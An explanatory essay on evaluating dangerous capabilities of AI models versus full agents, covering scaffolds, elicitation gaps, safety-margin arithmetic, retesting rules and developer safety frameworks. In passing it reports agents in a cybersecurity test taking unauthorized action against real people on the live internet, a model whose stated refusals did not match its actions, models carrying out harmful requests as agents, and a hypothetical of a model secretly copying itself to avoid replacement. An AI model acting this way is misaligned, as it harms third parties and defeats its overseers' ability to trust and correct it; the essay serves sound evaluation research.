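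A high general score is a good reason to test a system more thoroughly, but a low score justifies skipping tests only if the system's training and tools closely resemble those of systems that evaluators have already tested.

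## Should dangerous-capability tests cover the model or the full agent?

Evaluators should test both. If a base model can give serious help toward an attack by itself, an attacker needs only access to the model. But if the base model fails, an agent built on it may still succeed, so evaluators have to test agents before concluding that a system lacks a dangerous capability. Even then, the conclusion covers only agents with similar tools, computing power and effort behind them.

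| Test | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | The model is dangerous without any tools | Very little about agents |
| Agent with a simple scaffold | An attacker with modest skills could get the same result | A better scaffold might still succeed |
| Agent with the best available scaffold | A skilled attacker could get the same result | The capability is probably missing with today's tools |

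The rows differ in elicitation, the techniques used to bring out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several, including prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and building the model into an agent. An elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better techniques.

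### Two scaffolds and one general score

A scaffold can help a little with everything or a lot with a few tasks. Suppose scaffold A adds 1 to the log-odds of success on every task. For a task that the agent used to complete 30% of the time,

log-odds before = ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85

success after = σ(−0.85 + 1) = 54%

Scaffold B adds 3 on one task in ten and nothing on the others. If the agent used to complete that task 5% of the time,

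log-odds before = ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94

success after = σ(−2.94 + 3) = 51%

Averaged over all tasks, scaffold B adds only 0.3. Spread evenly, that would raise a 30% task to just 37%.

A general score would register scaffold A but could easily miss scaffold B. Cybench, for example, has 40 cybersecurity challenges. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving each, scaffold A raises the expected number solved from 12 to between 21 and 22. If the agent instead has a 5% chance on four of the challenges and 30% on the rest, and scaffold B helps with those four, the expected number rises from 11 to 13. With one attempt at each challenge, luck alone would typically change the total by about four between runs, twice the gain from scaffold B.

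Scaffold B can still be more dangerous than Scaffold A. Suppose an attack has five steps that all have to succeed, and an agent has a 90% chance on four of them but only 5% on the last. The attack succeeds 3% of the time. Scaffold A improves every step and raises this to 11%. Scaffold B raises it to 34% if it helps with the weak step.

Real scaffolds combine both patterns. Hardy and colleagues estimated that a scaffold's fit with particular tasks was the largest source of variation between agents, which suggests that the second pattern is common.

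### How much do models gain without retraining?

Concern about such gains is older than today's agents. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and small amounts of further training. To compare them, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain:

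gain = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Any further training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Toolformer, for example, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computing power to train. In another case, GPT-3.5 in an elaborate agent scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompts at writing short programs. That implies a gain of more than 10, but the scaffold used about 80 times as much computing power to produce its answers.

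The individual figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results, and people who invent a technique tend to report the benchmarks where it does best. A gain can also look enormous because more training would barely help on that benchmark. For one set of questions, Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from two data points and got a gain of about 400, which they call very uncertain.

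The measure also fails for tasks that no base model can do alone. A model can't open a web page without software to fetch it, no matter how long developers train the model. Its success rate without a scaffold is 0, so the gain on the log-odds scale is infinite. For such tasks, evaluators learn more by comparing one agent with another than by comparing the model with the agent.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish between general and narrow improvements, a distinction similar to the one between scaffolds A and B. Asking a model to reason step by step helps with many tasks, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Both kinds can increase danger. One general agent researched a person online and drafted a personalized phishing email, though with serious mistakes. Another team connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the resulting system could synthesize several chemicals.

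Later results also show large gains. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites three of the four results in this table. The fourth is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and with the best public one.

| Work | Lower elicitation | Higher elicitation | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning competitions (o1-preview, solutions better than the median person's) | 13.6% | 59.1% | 2.2 |
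| Software repair (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 33% | 62% | 1.2 |
| Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle | About 7% | Up to 74% | 3.6 |
| Questions about dates, without and with tools | 3.9% | 27.3% | 2.2 |

The competitions are the closest of these to AI research, and a scaffold took a model from rarely beating the median competitor there to usually doing so. The last row compares similar models rather than the same one, so part of that gain may not come from the tools. All four gains are calculated from average success rates, which understate the gain on a typical task when tasks differ in difficulty.

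In cybersecurity, the result depends partly on how much work evaluators let an agent do. Help Net Security reports that AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a success rate of 80%. A well-funded attacker might not stop at that limit. Elicitation also matters for the success rate, because adding 1.4 to the log-odds of completing a task raises the rate from 50% to 80%. Even small settings can matter. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia studied which variables affect the results of agent tests. They ran two open models on Cybench and a second set of 79 tasks, varying settings that included temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

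Biology tests commonly allow models several attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the methods reported by eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These include flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model with an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, a gain of 2.4 in log-odds.

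Only someone who can tell which attempt succeeded benefits from that gain. A hacker can often find out in seconds by running the program. Someone with five different laboratory plans may have to try each one, which takes weeks and uses up materials. The same elicitation technique may therefore overstate the danger in biology but reflect it fairly in cybersecurity.

### Answers to questions and behavior in action

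Whether an agent can cause harm is a different question from whether it would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability as something a system would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency to behave in a certain way. Their argument concerns propensities. Many safety tests describe a situation to a base model in a few sentences and ask what it would do. Inferring from the answer that an agent is safe requires *scaffold-generalization*, their term for the assumption that the model's answers carry over to its behavior with a scaffold.

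They give four reasons to doubt this assumption:

| | Questionnaire | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A short description that states the important facts | A stream of messages and files in which those facts may be buried |
| Output | Often a choice between a few answers | Almost anything a person could do at a computer |
| Interaction | Usually one reply | Many steps, each of which depends on earlier results |
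| Processing | No memory of earlier sessions | Plans, notes and stored memories |

In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and has to answer whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same situation might come across the news in a staff email, between messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody asks the agent a moral question, and copying itself is one of thousands of things it could do next.

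The best evidence against scaffold-generalization comes from experiments that test the same models in conversation and as agents. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out as agents, even without jailbreaking. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not in agentic tasks.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite the large gains from scaffolds in the competitions and the Game of 24, but these are gains in what models can do and don't show a change in what models are inclined to do. They also argue that developers would have little reason to build scaffolds if a model's answers already predicted what agents do. But developers build scaffolds to get more work done, which a scaffold could achieve without affecting the model's inclinations. A questionnaire might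 still be useful for comparing models if the models that answer well also tend to behave better as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and consider the question open.

An accident in 2026 fits the argument for testing the full agent. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI later replayed the scenario and separately asked Claude Mythos 5 about attacking. It often answered that attacking would be harmful, so its answers were a poor guide to its actions.

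Rare behavior also takes many runs to find. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, a test of 122 runs has a 29% chance of finding no example.

Question-and-answer tests can still measure capability. A model that correctly answers hard questions about virology has that knowledge, whatever it would do with it. But a model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as one that doesn't know how to do it, and it may stop refusing once it is part of an agent. Capability tests should therefore use a version of the model without safety training, and propensity tests should use the version and scaffold that people will have.

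### What do current rules require?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed rules on scaffolds. It is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it have to show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the legal obligations that the code covers took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

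The code's rules for the most advanced models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They apply to models and not to complete AI systems, but developers still have to consider the software that others may build around a model and the computing power available to it. When testing a model, they must at least

- match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage, and
- match the scaffolds and tools with which they expect people to use the model.

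Developers must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for later improvements. The code does not specify its size.

A developer has to reassess a model and update its safety report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through additional tools or more computing power, or if its use in other systems changes materially. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it generally has to send the EU's AI Office an updated report every six months.

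The code allows a shortcut for a model that is no more capable than one already judged safe. The developer can rely on quick benchmarks if they measure the specific dangerous capability as well as general ability. This condition is sensible because a general score alone could miss the kind of gain that scaffold B provides. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

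Anthropic's policy has moved in the opposite direction, from fixed rules to broad judgment. The first version, from 2023, called for using 1% of computing power for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before a dangerous threshold. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations in the first year left out basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers. It also could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed, and dropped both numbers in 2024. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that a sixfold buffer would sometimes have been too small, since several of the gains they reported were more than twentyfold in roughly the same unit.

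Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still had explicit rules on elicitation. Evaluators had to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with scaffolds, further training and expert prompts, and test models without safety training. They also had to allow for improvements that a moderately well-funded group could make in the following months. A full reassessment was due after six months' worth of new elicitation techniques, even if the model hadn't changed.

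These rules are missing from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July. Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with evidence about its models' capabilities. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. The policy does not explicitly require an analysis when an existing model gets a new scaffold. Anthropic explained in 2024 that specific methods can quickly become outdated. That is a fair point, but outsiders now have less to check its testing against.

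Microsoft's safety framework has fairly demanding language on elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage on using several agents together, improving prompts, and "connecting the model to whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance". Under the framework, the effort should reflect the resources of the relevant attackers. The review gives Microsoft 75% on this point, taking marks off because the framework doesn't explain what resources it assumes attackers have.

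The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists possible dangers for which OpenAI is still developing elicitation techniques. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and plans to combine frequent tests that need few resources with occasional thorough ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that OpenAI can reopen an assessment when it has new data. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May that relates its practices to California law and the EU code, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for both.

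In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal programming and hacking tests and on expert opinion. For the highest level of risk, its framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release. The decision did not require proof that the model was dangerous, which is the right standard when nobody has tried every scaffold.

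### Which scaffolds should evaluators test?

The best testing policy depends on how much of an agent's success comes from integrated competence and how much from tool breadth:

| Decision | If integrated competence matters most | If tool breadth matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds to test | A few strong general-purpose ones | Specialized ones for each dangerous task |
| Safety margin | The usual gain from a better scaffold | The largest plausible gain on that task |
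| Reason to retest | A clear rise in general performance | Any tool that helps with a step the agent can't yet do |

If AI systems have integrated competence, a good scaffold brings out the same ability in every task. Evaluators could then use harmless tasks, such as repairing software, to find the best scaffolds for the dangerous-capability tests. Two or three would be enough to make sure no single scaffold was holding the model back.

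If tool breadth is closer to the truth, the best scaffold for repairing software may be a poor choice for hacking. Evaluators then need to identify what stops the agent in each kind of attack and give it the best available tool for that obstacle. They also need specialists, because someone who has never worked in a laboratory is unlikely to know which software would help a novice most. The EU code requires evaluation teams with expertise in the relevant field, and that requirement matters much more under tool breadth.

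Testing more scaffolds helps, but with diminishing returns. Suppose evaluators have tested nine scaffolds on a dangerous task, and a tenth appears that is no different in kind from the others. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 10% chance that the new one is. If evaluators had tested 19, the chance would be 5%. But new scaffolds keep appearing, and once there are nine untested ones alongside the original nine, there is a 50% chance that the best of the eighteen is untested.

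The real chance is probably higher, since developers learn from earlier scaffolds and attackers choose tools for the attack they have in mind. Evaluators therefore have to leave a margin for future scaffolds, because testing more of today's isn't enough to cover them.

### How large should the safety margin be?

If evaluators want an agent's success on a dangerous task to stay below some limit after a later gain, today's result has to be below

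σ(log-odds of the limit − expected gain)

With a limit of 50%, whose log-odds are 0, the two scaffolds from before lead to very different margins:

| Gain that evaluators allow for | Highest acceptable result today |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (scaffold B's average gain) | 43% |
| 1 (scaffold A's gain on every task) | 27% |
| 3 (scaffold B's gain where it helps) | 5% |

If the integrated-competence view is right, a better scaffold will help about as much with dangerous tasks as with harmless ones, so evaluators can use harmless tasks to estimate the gain. If the tool-breadth view is right, the average gain is badly misleading. An agent that succeeds at a dangerous task 40% of the time would pass a test with a safety margin of 0.3 in log-odds, but a tool that adds 3 in log-odds would raise its success rate to 93%.

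According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 approach to testing counted a task as passed if the model succeeded just 10% of the time. On the same scale, a model just below that line would need a gain of 2.2 to reach 50%. That margin would have roughly covered the improvement in machine-learning competitions but not the one in the Game of 24. However, a model had to pass at least half of the tasks to meet the evaluation's threshold. This rule makes sense if the tasks reflect one general ability, but it would miss a scaffold that makes a model dangerous on one task in ten.

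Gains measured on old models may also understate the gains on newer ones, since Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more from techniques like these. But in the experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues, the change of scaffold that rescued the weakest model slightly hurt the strongest, so no single margin will be right for every model.

A strict margin also takes many attempts to check. For a catastrophic attack, a 50% limit would be far too high. With a limit of 10% and a possible gain of 3 in log-odds, today's success rate has to be below about 0.5%. To show that with 95% confidence, evaluators would need around 540 attempts without a single success, compared with about 60 for the 50% limit.

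Evaluators can often save money by testing the steps of an attack separately, because each step succeeds more often than the whole attack and so takes fewer attempts to measure. Separate tests also show how many obstacles remain. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of three steps and a 5% chance on each of the other two. A tool that completely solves one of the hard steps would raise the whole attack's success rate to only about 4%. If just one step were hard and the other four each had a 90% chance, the same kind of tool would raise it to about 66%. An agent with two independent obstacles is therefore safer than its overall score suggests, while one with a single obstacle may need stronger safeguards well before anyone builds the missing tool.

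### When should a new tool trigger a retest?

Retesting on a fixed schedule works reasonably well when progress is gradual and general. If scaffolds improve a little each month, evaluators can estimate how much of the margin six months of improvements will use up. They can also run each new scaffold on cheap, harmless tasks and repeat the dangerous-capability tests once the gain has used up half the margin.

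A specialized tool can use up the whole safety margin in a day without changing the agent's performance on harmless tasks, so the decision whether to retest has to depend on what the tool does. A new spreadsheet program wouldn't normally call for another test of hacking ability, but a tool that searches software for exploitable flaws should, even if the agent's general score hasn't changed. More memory or a much larger computing budget should also call for a retest, because these can help with many steps at once.

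If a tool affects only one step, evaluators can retest that step first and run the full set of tests only if the result is worrying. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, similarly separates light evaluations from full ones in its example safety framework and specifies when to run each during development and use.

A practical rule could combine the two approaches:

- Before adding a tool to its own product, a developer tests the dangerous steps that the tool could help with.
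- If a new scaffold clearly raises general performance, the developer repeats the tests for all dangerous capabilities.
- If neither happens, the developer still repeats the full tests every six months, because outsiders may have found techniques it doesn't know about.

The last part matters because developers don't control most scaffolds. Anyone with access to a model can build one, and the EU code's rule on matching expected scaffolds covers other companies' products only if the developer knows about them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers watch how customers use their models and step in when an improvement looks risky. That could work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. If people can download the model, the developer can neither see new scaffolds nor withdraw the model, so the original margin has to cover everything users might add later.

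### Are full-agent tests worth the cost?

Agent tests can take far more computing power, work and time than written questions. Testing a model with five scaffolds on 40 tasks, with five attempts at each task, requires 1,000 runs. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, those runs could use 2.5 billion tokens. People also have to build realistic environments, read the records of what the agents did, and fix software bugs that make a capable agent look weak. The EU code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

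Testing too often can make the results worse. Anthropic used to test every three months and found that this rushed its elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities. In 2024 it moved to testing every six months so that its teams could be more thorough.

The tests can also be dangerous. AISI's agents had real internet access. This makes a hacking test more realistic, but it also allowed the agents to act against real people. Evaluators can isolate an agent from the internet, but then they may underestimate what it could do with online tools.

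These costs are a good reason to run cheap tests first, but not to rely on them alone. If the base model already succeeds at a dangerous task, evaluators can skip the agent tests and move on to safeguards. If the best-equipped agent fails by a wide margin, they can usually skip weaker agents with the same kinds of tools. This limits the expensive work to uncertain cases.

A more fundamental objection to testing the full agent is that nobody can list future scaffolds, so the test covers only a few existing agents. Testing only the base model doesn't solve this problem, because people can add the same unknown scaffolds to it later.

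Evaluators can also estimate what a future tool could do without knowing how it will work. They can complete one step of a task for the agent and see if it manages the rest. If it still fails, a tool for that step alone would not make it dangerous. If it succeeds, that step is the last obstacle, and evaluators know which kind of tool to watch for. Ríos-García and colleagues did something similar when they replayed the first steps of successful runs, which helped on some scientific tasks but not on others.

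This method may not account for a future tool that replaces several steps at once or opens up a route to the same harm that the evaluators never considered. Completing a step by hand can also require dangerous information that evaluators would rather not produce, especially in biology. But the method lets evaluators check a much shorter list of obstacles instead of an endless list of possible scaffolds, and experts can review that list whenever a new kind of tool appears.
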